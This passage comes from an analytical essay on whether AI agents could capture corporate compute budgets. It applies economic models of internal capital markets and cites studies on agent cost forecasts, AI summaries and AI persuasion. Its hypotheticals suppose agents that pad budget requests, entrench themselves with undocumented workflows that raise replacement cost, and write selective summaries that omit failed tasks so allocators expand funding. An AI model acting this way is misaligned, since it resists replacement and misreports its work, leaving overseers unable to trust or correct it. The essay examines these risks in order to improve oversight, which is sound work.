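The agents in the study underestimated, which is the opposite of padding, but their budgets didn't depend on their answers, so the study shows how they err when they have nothing to gain. Newer models may overestimate, at least when forecasting time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent agents how long various tasks would take them, and most of the forecasts were too long. An allocator might suspect padding after a series of such forecasts, although these agents had no budget to gain either.

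Agents are also too sure of their estimates. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of giving a range that should contain the actual token usage 90% of the time. The ranges the agent gave before starting work contained the actual usage only 52.7% of the time, compared with 82% for a statistical model trained on past runs. An honest agent that learned it was overconfident would widen its range, which would raise the upper end. If it then asked for enough to cover that upper end, its request would look the same as a padded one.

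*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) suggests how large an honest margin could be. The study ran one model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five software bugs, varying the task description and the amount of reasoning. A cost forecast for a new bug based only on the other four was typically off by 161%. One trial run on the new bug, costing 11 cents, cut the typical error to 36%. Even then, the forecast had to be multiplied by 1.9 to cover the actual cost in 90% of the settings. On that basis, a team that expected to need $14,400 could request $27,360 in good faith, and a team that simply wanted more money could request the same sum for the same stated reason.

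That reason is much weaker when the agent does the same kind of task many times. TechRepublic warns that a thirtyfold variation between runs becomes a serious budget problem at hundreds or thousands of tasks a day. The sum at risk does grow with volume, but it shrinks as a share of the bill, as long as one expensive run doesn't make others more likely. Suppose a reply costs 36 cents on average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of another 36 cents. For 40,000 replies, the standard deviation of the total is:

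$0.36 × √40,000 = $72

This is 0.5% of the expected $14,400, so a reserve of a few hundred dollars would cover almost any month of bad luck.

If the department is wrong about the average number of calls, the error affects every reply and doesn't average out, so its forecast could be thousands of dollars off. But the department has run a trial, so it should know that average fairly well, and the allocator can ask to see the records. This makes a request for nearly double the expected cost much easier to believe for one unfamiliar task than for 40,000 replies a month.

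### Whether a meter leaves anything to pad

Metered usage seems to make padding pointless, because the company pays only for the tokens it uses. If the support agent has permission to spend $21,600 and spends $14,400, the company keeps the other $7,200. If unused budget costs almost nothing, h in the reserve formula is close to zero, and even an honest request should cover almost every possible need.

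The well-known budget problems of 2026 are also evidence against padding, since the companies involved seem to have budgeted too little. Besides Uber, TechRepublic cites Microsoft, which ended its Claude Code licences after using up its AI allocation for the year, and the travel company Priceline, where the cost of renewing AI development tools rose unexpectedly.

Even when agents are billed by use, unused budget can keep money from other projects. A finance team with $100,000 for agents may set aside the full $21,600 for support and turn down another project that needs $7,200. It could approve more than $100,000 in total and count on some departments to underspend, but then it would have to guess which requests contained slack. A high limit also permits later spending, as the conglomerate's unspent budgets did when the windfalls arrived.

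An agent can use up a spare allowance much faster than a business unit can spend one on building a factory. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work on a task for the whole of a set period. When the period was 16 times as long, GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times as long, GPT-5.6 Sol 5 times and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish the task and then slept.

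These agents had instructions to use the whole period, so the results don't show that agents fill their budgets unprompted. Nabi and colleagues found that stating a limit without enforcing it had little effect on spending. Agents whose instructions gave an unenforced limit of about 1,500 tokens used 9,281 per run, close to the 10,088 they used when the instructions gave no limit. But a sponsor who wanted to hide a padded request could tell the agent to keep working until the allowance ran out. Spending would then match the plan, so comparing the two would not expose the padding.

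When a team pads its request for reserved capacity, the amount wasted depends largely on whether the team has to release the hours it isn't using. Other teams can quickly take up released hours, as they did at OpenAI in August 2026, but hours that aren't released go to waste.

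## How headquarters come to misallocate capital

The third premise of the capture argument is that allocators give way to influence and grant more than they otherwise would. A padded request does little harm if headquarters refuses it. The best evidence on this premise comes from research on internal capital markets, the economists' term for how a company moves funds among its units. Some economists think headquarters mostly sends money where it will earn the most. Others think unit managers can pull money towards themselves, even when headquarters knows it would earn more elsewhere.

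### Headquarters as a picker of winners

Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, makes the optimistic case by comparing headquarters with a bank. Suppose two businesses could each borrow $2.5 million against their assets. A bank can't refuse one business and lend its share to the other, because the refused business would borrow elsewhere. A headquarters that owns both can borrow $5 million against their combined assets and divide it as it likes. Stein calls this winner-picking and writes that "headquarters' job is to pick winners and losers in this competition" (quoted in Brusco and Panunzi, 2005).

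A small example shows what winner-picking is worth. Let a unit with capital I produce θk(I), where θ is the unit's productivity and k(I) = 2√I, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. All amounts are in millions of dollars. The strong unit has a productivity of 2 and the weak unit 1. As separate companies with 2.5 each, they produce about 9.49 in total. Headquarters can do better by moving capital until the last dollar adds the same amount in both units:

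2 / √I(strong) = 1 / √I(weak)

This gives the strong unit 4 and the weak unit 1, and total output rises to 10.

Stein's argument holds even if the chief executive is self-interested. An executive who enjoys running a large empire may raise too much money from investors, but with a fixed sum to divide, she would still rather have a more valuable empire than a less valuable one. If her enjoyment rises with total output, she prefers the split of 4 and 1, as a selfless executive would.

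Stein also concludes that internal capital markets may work better in companies with a narrow focus. Headquarters only has to rank projects against each other, which is easier when they are alike. A committee that funds five coding agents could rank them correctly even if every forecast of token use was 40% too low. But if only one agent understated its forecast, the committee could rank that agent too high.

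Brusco and Panunzi argue that winner-picking can also give managers less reason to earn profits, because headquarters may hand those profits to another unit.

### Managers who bargain for more

Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, add self-interested unit managers to this picture. Their model has two periods. In the first, each manager divides a fixed amount of time, h, between productive effort, e, and rent-seeking, r:

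e + r = h

In the main version of the model, rent-seeking means polishing a résumé, for example by attending industry conventions and accepting needless speaking engagements. This produces nothing for the company but raises g(r), the value of the manager's outside option if he leaves.

In the second period, the chief executive divides new capital between the units and negotiates with the managers. By then they know their units well, so output would fall if they left. Managers also enjoy running something large. Each gets a private benefit, such as perks or prestige, equal to a fraction γ of his unit's output. He stays if his cash wage, w, and his private benefit are together worth at least as much as leaving:

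w + γθk(I) ≥ g(r)

Scharfstein and Stein call this the retention constraint. It can be met without any cash wage if the unit is productive and has plenty of capital.

Managers of weak units do more rent-seeking, partly because they give up less output to do it. An hour away from productive work loses half as much output in a unit with a productivity of 1 as in one with a productivity of 2. Managers of weak units also have more to gain. The manager of a strong unit already has a large budget and enjoys it too much to leave, so an outside offer wouldn't get him anything extra.

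In the example, let γ be 0.1 and suppose that rent-seeking can give either manager an outside option worth 0.3, or $300,000. At the efficient split, the strong unit produces 8, so its manager's private benefit is 0.8 and he has no reason to seek the outside option. The weak unit produces 2, so its manager's private benefit is only 0.2. He will seek the outside option as long as the lost output costs him less than the 0.1 he would gain.

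The chief executive can then keep him by paying 0.1 in cash, or by enlarging his unit until he enjoys it enough to stay:

0.1 × 2√I = 0.3, so I = 2.25

The strong unit is left with 2.75. Its manager's private benefit falls to about 0.66, which is still more than he could get by leaving. But total output falls from 10 to about 9.63, so the company loses $367,000 of output to avoid paying a manager $100,000.

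### Why a chief executive pays in capital

If investors made this decision themselves, they would mostly use cash to keep the manager. Rent-seeking by managers therefore isn't enough to explain bad allocation. In Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts' earlier model, lobbying wastes managers' time but headquarters still invests correctly. Scharfstein and Stein attribute the bad allocation to the chief executive, who works for the investors but has different interests.

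She also gets a private benefit from output, equal to a fraction φ of what both units produce. In the simplest version of the model, she can spend any cash she doesn't pay to managers on herself, so she treats wages as coming out of her own pocket. She therefore maximises:

φ × total output − cash wages

An executive acting purely for investors would behave as if φ were 1. If φ is 0.1, moving to the split of 2.25 and 2.75 costs her about $37,000 in private benefits but saves her $100,000 in cash. The table shows her choice at different values of φ.

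| Chief executive's choice | Weak unit's capital | Strong unit's capital | Cash to the weak unit's manager | Total output | Investors' loss (output and cash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient split, cash only | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| Best for her if φ = 1 | 1.16 | 3.84 | 0.08 | 9.99 | 0.09 |
| Best for her if φ = 0.3 | 1.54 | 3.46 | 0.05 | 9.92 | 0.13 |
| Best for her if φ = 0.1 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 0 | 9.63 | 0.37 |

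Even an executive acting for investors would move a little capital to the weak unit. At the efficient split, the last dollar earns the same in both units, so moving a few dollars loses almost no output but reduces the cash wage straight away. She goes all the way to 2.25 only if φ is below about 0.12. Scharfstein and Stein also derive a limit on how far she will go. The last dollar in the strong unit can earn at most this many times as much as the last dollar in the weak one:

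1 + γ / φ

With γ at 0.1, the limit is 1.1 for an executive acting for investors and 2 for one whose φ is 0.1.

In this model, the chief executive knows exactly what each unit could do with the money and still misallocates it. Checking the figures in the units' requests would not prevent the loss, because nobody is deceiving her.

Scharfstein and Stein acknowledge that it is extreme to assume the chief executive can pocket unspent wages, but their argument requires only that she have some reason to save cash. For example, she may plan to sell shares soon and want to report high profits. Investors see the savings on wages in this year's earnings, while the damage from misplaced capital comes later. Investors can check the company's total capital spending, but in the model they can't enforce a particular split between units. Giving her less cash for wages would make the misallocation worse,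 because she would then have only capital to pay with.

The distortion is largest when a very weak unit shares a company with a very strong one. If both units are weak, taking capital from one manager to satisfy the other creates a new problem, so the chief executive pays both in cash and invests efficiently. If both are moderately strong, the outcome can depend on what the managers expect of each other. Each may seek rents only because he fears the other will do so and take some of his capital, and both end up worse off.

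Central allocation can still be worthwhile. In the example, even the worst split produces more than the 9.49 that the two units would produce as separate companies with equal capital.

Scharfstein and Stein think the lesson applies well beyond chief executives. People in organisations tend to reward cooperation with whatever resources they control, because they often can't pay in cash. A head of engineering who has no say over salaries might offer a valued colleague more compute. OpenAI's staff would probably appreciate such an offer, given how many colleagues they said they would give up to keep their agents. A company that froze pay while expanding its AI budget might therefore see more people trade tokens for cooperation.

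### Managers who make themselves hard to replace

Scharfstein and Stein also describe a "scorched earth" version of rent-seeking. Instead of looking for outside offers, the manager makes it harder for anyone else to do his job, for example by setting up an opaque accounting system or hiding information. If he leaves, the unit's output falls from θk(I) to:

θk(I) − g(r)

Here g(r) is the damage the manager's departure would do to the company, which grows with the effort he has put into making his departure harmful. This is a model of entrenchment because his bargaining power comes entirely from that potential damage, even if he has nowhere else to go.

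The damage benefits the manager only if he can claim part of what the company saves by keeping him. If the chief executive could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, she would offer nothing extra to a manager with no alternative, and his effort would be wasted. Scharfstein and Stein report that the two versions of rent-seeking otherwise lead to broadly similar results.

For an AI agent, the cost of replacement limits how much excess spending a company will put up with:

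largest tolerable monthly excess = replacement cost / months allowed to recover it

In the earlier example, replacing an entrenched support agent would cost $300,000. If finance approves a replacement only when it pays for itself within 24 months, the agent can cost up to $12,500 a month more than its replacement would and still be kept. If the agent also builds undocumented workflows that would cost $60,000 to reconstruct, the limit rises to $15,000. Documentation that cut the replacement cost to $120,000 would lower the limit to $5,000.

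In each case, the company needs to know why switching became expensive. If the agent documented its work on other teams' systems but not on the systems only it could run, the difference would suggest that the agent influenced the cost of switching. If it documented nothing, the company has a maintenance problem that happens to protect the agent from being replaced.

### Social ties to the chief executive

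Models can show how influence might distort a budget, but not how often it does. In *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets*, Duchin and Sosyura (2013) looked for the effect in S&P 500 companies and found that managers with social ties to the chief executive received 9.2% more capital than others, or about $5.3 million more a year.

Duchin and Sosyura's 2011 draft covers 224 companies with 888 divisions between 2000 and 2008, excluding financial firms and regulated utilities. The researchers counted a division manager as having a tie to the chief executive if the two had previously worked at the same company or sat on the same board, had degrees from the same university, or belonged to the same non-profit organisation, such as a club or charity. About 16% of managers had a tie through past work, 5% through a university and 4% through a non-profit. The researchers compared each manager's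 ties with those of the other division managers in the same company. They controlled for the division's size, performance and investment opportunities, and for rough measures of the manager's ability, such as the average test scores at his or her college.

The draft gives a slightly smaller estimate, 8.5% more capital for a one-standard-deviation increase in ties. Formal influence had no significant effect in either version. The draft's measures of it include a seat on the board, seniority, years at the company and high pay. Ties to the finance chief or the board had only a weak positive effect.

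A manager might get on well with the chief executive because the division receives a lot of money. Duchin and Sosyura therefore repeated their analysis excluding any ties formed while the manager was at the company, and got similar results.

The study also examined what happened when a company changed its chief executive but kept the same manager in charge of a division. The division received more capital if its manager had stronger ties to the new chief executive than to the old one, and less if the ties were weaker. The manager's ability was presumably the same before and after, so this is the study's best evidence that ties themselves bring in money. It isn't conclusive, because a new chief executive who once worked with a division's manager may also know that division's industry and prefer to invest in it.

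Connected managers also tended to get jobs in divisions that already received more capital. Duchin and Sosyura estimate that extra capital after their appointment mattered about twice as much as the choice of division.

Giving connected managers more money isn't necessarily a mistake, since a chief executive may get better information from someone she knows and trusts. Duchin and Sosyura found evidence of both favouritism and better information. Ties were associated with less efficient investment and a lower company value at companies with weak governance, which they measured in the draft by weak shareholder rights and low shareholdings among managers and large institutions. At companies that outsiders found hard to understand, where few analysts published forecasts or the forecasts varied widely and were inaccurate, ties were associated with more efficient investment and a higher value.

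Other research also suggests that a chief executive's view of a manager affects budgets. Duchin and Sosyura cite a survey by Graham, Harvey and Puri (2010), in which that view was the second most important factor in allocating capital, after a project's net present value (its expected returns minus its costs, in today's money). Glaser and colleagues found that powerful managers in one conglomerate gained more from windfalls than their peers did.

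These results support the third premise for human managers. Informal influence seems to change how much money a unit gets, and sometimes this hurts the company. But the average effect of 9.2% is modest and includes cases in which the extra money was well spent.

### Whether diversified companies misallocate capital

Economists have argued for decades about whether companies with several lines of business allocate capital badly overall. They usually measure investment opportunities with Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. A high Q suggests investors expect further investment to pay off. A division has no share price of its own, so researchers usually assign it the typical Q of independent companies in its industry.

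*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (Scharfstein, 1998) studied 165 diversified conglomerates in 1979. Their divisions in high-Q manufacturing industries tended to invest less than independent companies in the same industries, and those in low-Q industries tended to invest more. Economists call this pattern "socialism", because strong divisions subsidise weak ones. It was stronger where management owned little of the company, as the model with two layers of self-interest predicts. By 1994, only 53 of the 165 were still free-standing diversified conglomerates. Another 55 had sold unrelated divisions to focus on one business, and their investment had become more like that of independent companies.

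Ozbas and Scharfstein (2010), in *Evidence on the Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, also found that conglomerates' unrelated divisions responded less to investment opportunities than independent companies did. The gap arose mainly because divisions in high-Q industries invested too little. It remained in comparisons with independent companies of similar size, age and profitability, and was again larger where top managers owned little of the company.

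Critics doubt that independent companies are a fair comparison for a conglomerate's divisions. Businesses in the same industry can have quite different prospects, and those that end up in conglomerates may differ from those that stay independent. Judith Chevalier tested this by studying companies before they merged, when no headquarters could yet have moved money between them. She found some of the same patterns, though weaker.

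One way to avoid comparing different businesses is to follow the same division before and after it leaves its parent company. Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein (1999), cited by Scharfstein and Stein, found that a division's investment responded much more to Q after it separated. But companies are most likely to separate a division when the arrangement is working badly, so the results don't show how a typical company allocates money.

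Researchers have also studied whether diversified companies are worth less than their parts would be as separate companies, a shortfall economists call the conglomerate discount. Eulerich and Fligge (2024), in *Reevaluating the conglomerate discount in Germany*, report that earlier estimates range from 1 to 34%, even within the same country. They found a discount of 7.9 to 11.5% in about 6,000 annual observations of German companies between 2000 and 2019. The discount disappeared when they accounted for the circumstances that lead companies to diversify, and they conclude that diversification doesn't cause the lower value.

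The discount is weak evidence that headquarters misallocate capital. A company can have a low share price because its accounts are hard to understand or its businesses are hard to coordinate, even if it divides its capital well. In a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Marin points out that conglomerates are more productive than single-product companies and account for 91% of US manufacturing sales. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they waste capital on a large scale.

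Unequal returns within a company don't prove misallocation either. Kehrig and Vincent (2025), in *Good Dispersion, Bad Dispersion*, found that most of the variation in what an extra dollar of capital or labour earns is between plants of the same company. This variation, which economists commonly treat as a sign of waste, can arise when a company does best by investing in one plant at a time, using money from the others, to avoid expensive outside finance. For example, if it can afford to rebuild only one of two plants this year, an extra dollar earns more in the second plant until that plant is rebuilt next year. The paper supports this explanation with US Census data on manufacturers.

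A finance team could make the same mistake with compute. If one department's agent has a large budget this quarter and another's has a long queue, an extra token may well be worth more to the second. Capture could explain this, but so could a company's plan to fund an expensive trial in one department before turning to the next. The team can't tell which from a single quarter's figures.

Some companies do seem to allocate capital sensibly. Khanna and Tice (2001) studied how retailers responded when Wal-Mart entered their markets. Investment followed profitability more closely at retailers that ran both discount and more expensive stores than at those that ran only discount stores. The businesses within these mixed retailers were closely related, so the result fits Stein's prediction that headquarters picks winners better when it oversees similar units.

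Researchers therefore still disagree about how well companies allocate capital internally on average, but some differences between companies are better established. Misallocation seems worse where top managers own little of the company. Scharfstein and Stein also cite evidence that it is worse where the units' prospects differ widely. A poor choice of comparison companies seems unlikely to explain these findings alone, because the error would have to be larger in just the companies where the theory predicts more misallocation.

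The third premise doesn't depend on the average. It could be true of one budget in a company that allocates the rest well, and a badly run company might waste its money for reasons unrelated to influence.

### From managers to AI agents

Scharfstein and Stein's retention constraint doesn't apply to an AI agent. The agent has no salary and can't take a job elsewhere, so the company doesn't have to persuade it to stay. If the threat to leave were the only source of bargaining power, an agent would have none. The agent's vendor can refuse to renew the contract or demand a higher price, but that is an ordinary supplier negotiation, which the company settles in cash.

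Headquarters may overfund an agent to keep the manager who sponsors it. Suppose the head of customer support is considering an outside offer, and headquarters can't raise her salary. It might double her agent's budget instead, because a larger operation improves her standing. The agent would then have too large a budget, even if its reports were completely accurate. But it wouldn't have captured the money, because the sponsor's bargaining power caused the increase.

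Replacement cost applies more directly to agents, because an agent can become hard to replace without aiming to. If it repairs systems in ways that only it can follow, the company comes to depend on it. Someone still has to use that dependence to secure funding. A sponsor could do so by warning the committee that a smaller budget would put the systems at risk, and so could the agent if it writes the request.

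Agents can also make replacement easier, because they can document their work with little effort and their logs record what they did in more detail than most managers' files. Uber already sends tasks to different models partly according to price, which suggests that at least the model behind an agent can be easy to change. Whether agents become entrenched probably depends more on whether companies require such records than on anything in Scharfstein and Stein's model.

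The limit on a manager's time doesn't apply well to AI agents, because an agent could create dependence as a by-product of its normal work, without reducing its output. Weak units would still have more reason to exploit this. In the example, the strong unit's manager already earns more than he could by leaving, so he would gain nothing from rent-seeking even if it took no time from his work, while the weak unit's manager would gain the full $100,000.

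Duchin and Sosyura's findings on informal ties are suggestive but harder to apply to agents. If board seats and seniority make little difference to a manager's budget, an agent's lack of a formal position may not be much of a safeguard. But the ties in the study came from shared jobs, universities and clubs, and they may affect budgets through a loyalty that people don't feel towards software. Like a well-connected manager, an agent could still have regular contact with the allocator and some control over what the allocator hears.

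If such contact works as it does for managers, it should help where allocators know little about the projects they fund and do harm where oversight is weak. Both may well be true of a company that has recently started funding AI agents.

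## What access to company communications adds

Managers with ties to the chief executive may get more capital partly because of what they tell the chief executive. An AI agent that can read and write a company's email, chat and documents may have a similar advantage without personal ties. The second premise of the capture argument, that allocators depend on information the agent supplies, is most likely to hold for agents with such access.

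Companies give AI agents very different amounts of access to their communications. A support agent may see only customer messages, while agents at Uber can search records from across the company. It also matters whether the agent can write as well as read, and whether anyone relies on what it writes.

### Four things that access provides

An agent that can read calendars and meeting notes can learn who makes a decision, when they make it and which figures they used last time. Some ways of influencing a budget require this knowledge. In the earlier test case, an agent's usage climbed in the weeks that counted toward its next budget. The agent could have arranged this only if it knew which weeks those were. But an agent doing honest work also needs to know the schedule, because a finance committee wants its figures before it meets. A company therefore can't treat an agent's interest in the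 budget calendar as a sign of trouble.

An agent may also influence what information reaches the allocator. It might sort a finance director's inbox, search for files on request, or choose the documents for a meeting. A missing file is harder for the allocator to notice than a weak argument, because they may not know the file exists.

An agent that drafts or summarises documents can influence what goes out under someone else's name. A finance committee that knows a department head well may discount her optimism, but it is less likely to discount a slant that her agent added while tidying up the prose, especially if she didn't notice it either.

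Models do add such slants. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compared people's posts on disputed topics with versions that language models had improved. One model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, shifted the average opinion toward the "in favor" side on every topic except atheism, where the shift went the other way. The models expressed a positive opinion of atheism but tended to make other people's posts less favourable to it, so a company can't find out how an agent slants drafts by asking for its opinion. The slant also depended on instructions. The shift in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the text placed before the request became more conservative. The study shows that rewriting can change a document's position, but none of the posts was about budgets, and it doesn't show that agents change documents to suit themselves.

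Finally, one agent can be present in many teams. The same product might draft the support department's request, summarise it for finance and compile last quarter's results. An allocator could then mistake one source for several. Suppose the allocator starts out thinking that an expansion is as likely to be a good idea as a bad one, and then reads three favourable reports, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If the sources are independent, the odds in favour are:

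(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1

The allocator can be about 93% confident if the three reports are independent. But if all three repeat one agent's assessment, the evidence supports at most 70% confidence (odds of 0.7 / 0.3).

All four kinds of access matter less when the allocator has another way to learn the facts. A committee that reads the supplier's invoices and talks to the support staff depends much less on its agent than one that reads only a page the agent wrote, even if both committees' agents can see every message in the company.

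### A misleading summary with no false statements

Suppose an agent did 40 tasks last quarter at a cost of $2,000 each. Ten of them saved the company $5,000 each, and the other 30 saved nothing. The average saving was:

10 × $5,000 / 40 = $1,250

This is $750 less than each task cost, so an allocator who saw the full record would cut the agent's budget. But the allocator asks for a summary, and the agent lists the 10 successes and 10 of the other tasks. Each entry is accurate, and the list even looks candid, because half of it consists of failures. The average saving on the list is:

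10 × $5,000 / 20 = $2,500

The tasks now seem to earn $500 more than they cost, and the allocator expands the budget.

| | Tasks | Cost | Savings | Average saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 40 | $80,000 | $50,000 | $1,250 | Cut |
| Summary | 20 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $2,500 | Expand |

If the list includes all 10 successes, the decision reverses when more than half of the failures are missing. An agent choosing 20 of the 40 tasks at random would include all 10 successes only about once in 4,600 tries, so this selection was almost certainly not random. It could still be innocent, because a task that saved $5,000 gives the agent more to write about than one that saved nothing, and an employee asked for highlights might well have made the same choice. As with the support agent's ratings of its own drafts, an investigator could check whether the agent treats a rival's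 failures the same way.

Summaries can also distort a source when the model has nothing to gain. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had models summarise news interviews and Amazon product reviews, then used another model to compare the tone of each summary with that of its source. The tone changed in about one case in five. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which would hurt a good project's request. The study used GPT-3.5 and small open models, which are far behind current ones, so its error rate is probably out of date. But it shows that a slanted summary doesn't prove an agent was favouring itself.

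### The sceptical allocator

Economists' classic reply to worries about omission is that the reader should assume the worst about whatever is missing. Suppose the allocator knows that the agent did 40 tasks and has a result for each. If any of the 20 missing tasks had saved money, the agent would have listed it. The allocator therefore counts all 20 as failures and gets the correct average of $1,250, so the agent gains nothing by leaving them out.

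The same reasoning should lead every agent to disclose its full results. An agent with 30 successes will list them all so that nobody mistakes it for one with 29. Then the agent with 29 has the same reason to list all of its successes, and so on down to the agent with none. Economists call this unravelling. If unravelling always worked, an allocator could rely on an agent's summary without trusting the agent.

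Unravelling fails when the allocator doesn't know what the agent knows. Suppose the allocator has no idea how many tasks the agent did. The list of 20 might be the full record of an agent that did 20 tasks, or half the record of an agent that did 40. If p is the allocator's estimate of the chance that the list is complete, the expected average saving is:

p × $2,500 + (1 − p) × $1,250

This is more than the $2,000 cost of a task whenever p is above 0.6. An allocator who thinks the list is 70% likely to be complete will therefore expand the budget. That is the right decision on the evidence available, but the company loses money in the 30% of cases where the list is incomplete. An allocator who thinks the list is 50% likely to be complete will cut the budget, and will sometimes punish an honest agent that did 20 tasks and listed them all.

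Knowing the number of tasks isn't enough if some results may not exist yet. A repair that prevents breakdowns, for example, might take six months to show a saving. If nobody has measured the 20 missing tasks, the allocator's best guess may be that they went as well as the others, which gives an average of $2,500. If the agent is withholding 20 failures, the average is $1,250. The same formula applies, with p now the chance that the missing results are unavailable rather than withheld.

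A sceptical allocator also has to know which request the summarising agent favours. If the allocator asks for one page on three long requests, the agent has to leave out almost everything, and assuming the worst about each omission would mean rejecting all three. The allocator could distrust only the omissions that help the agent's favoured request, but that request is hard to identify if, say, the agent favours its own model family and one of the requests is for another product built on the same model.

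The allocator in these examples tries to correct for missing information, but real readers may not correct enough. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *First Impressions*, when they asked 278 people to judge four products they might buy for a friend, including a camera and garbage bags. Participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews in either order, rating the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers made a positive and a negative version of each summary by rewording a real one from Amazon.

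The summary moved people's opinion of a product by about 0.9 points on average when they read it before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had much the same influence either way. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. This is fairly reassuring, because it suggests that an allocator who reads the underlying files can recover from a slanted summary. But everyone in the experiment had to read the reviews, and there were only four, whereas a committee usually asks for a summary to avoid reading the files.

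Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews only 15.6% of the time, though it influenced them more in about 27 to 28% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that warning people to distrust AI may not help much, because the participants already distrusted it and didn't realise that it had influenced them. Choosing garbage bags for an imaginary friend is very different from dividing a compute budget, and a finance committee would presumably take more care.

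Summaries can also affect what people ask. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025) describes a field experiment in which researchers gave investors AI summaries of companies' annual reports during conference calls. Companies with a summary received 46% more questions from investors than those without, and more of the questions came from less experienced investors. The questions also stayed closer to the topics in the summary. More questions are useful if the summary is fair, but if a summary of an agent's results leaves out 20 failed tasks, a committee may have a lively discussion of those results without anyone mentioning the failures.

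### How strongly AI persuades people

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from politics. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy issues. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more.

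In another of the experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while an AI model increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no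 correlation with whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

These findings give some support to the assumption behind the earlier contest between departments, in which the side that sent more messages got more of the money. But they probably overstate an agent's advantage in a written budget request. The debaters had to write every reply during the conversation and couldn't paste in prepared text, whereas a department head may have a week to write a memo. An agent's speed would matter more if the allocator questioned it in chat.

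The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in the policy conversations again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading matters less for a budget request than for an election months away, because a committee may vote on the day it reads the request, and the approved budget then stays in place until the next review.

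Covert persuasion seems much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

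If budgets work the same way, an agent that slipped remarks about its own usefulness into unrelated work would achieve very little. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. A budget process offers less protection, since somebody has to read each request and question whoever prepared it. The experiment also tested covert argument on a public issue that people could read about elsewhere, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent withholds facts that the reader can't get from anyone else.

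Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies haven't translated into persuasion in the real world, even though political campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same models. This is a reasonable basis for doubting that AI persuasion has had large effects on elections, which researchers and journalists watch closely. It is weaker evidence about companies, because they rarely publish their internal budgets or the requests behind them.

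### From political opinions to budgets

Budget decisions differ from political opinions in ways that could make persuasion easier or harder. Most people already have views on public policy, while a finance committee may know nothing about an agent's trial except what the request contains. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew little about an issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). In this respect, an allocator considering a new kind of AI project may be easier to sway than a voter.

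Committees also have protections that the participants lacked. Each participant heard from one persuader, but a committee hears from several departments that want the same money. Its members know a requester has an interest in the outcome, can ask for records, and may have to explain the decision later. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their donation experiment involved only £1 and that the results might differ when more is at stake.

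A change of opinion doesn't always change a decision. Suppose committee members rate a request from 0 to 100 and vote for it if their rating is above 50. A shift of 13 points would win the vote of a member who started at 45, but not of one who started at 20 and moved to 33. Persuasion of this size would mostly affect close decisions. If the members' original ratings were sound, those are also the decisions where the company has the least to lose from a mistake.

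An experiment on investing comes closer to a budget decision, because it involved money and had a right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's product and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but less.

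The result on disclosure is the most relevant to companies. If readers don't discount advice from a chatbot with a declared interest, labelling a summary as written by an agent that stands to gain may not be enough to correct for the agent's bias. But the participants were individuals choosing online, without a finance analyst to compare the funds for them. Comparing two funds also has a known method, and an analyst who used it would presumably have ignored the chatbot.

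These experiments also assigned the AI a side to argue for. They measure how much a persuasive agent could achieve, which bears on the second and third premises. They don't test whether an agent would take its own side without being instructed to.

### When an AI system reads the request

Some of a request's readers may also be AI systems. A finance department could use an agent to score proposals, and at OpenAI an agent already judges whether coding agents have succeeded at their tasks. An AI reviewer can read files without tiring, so it could in principle check all 40 tasks instead of a list of 20. But the models acting as approvers in the Ramp study mostly followed a colleague's advice whether it was right or wrong, and AI reviewers may have their own biases.

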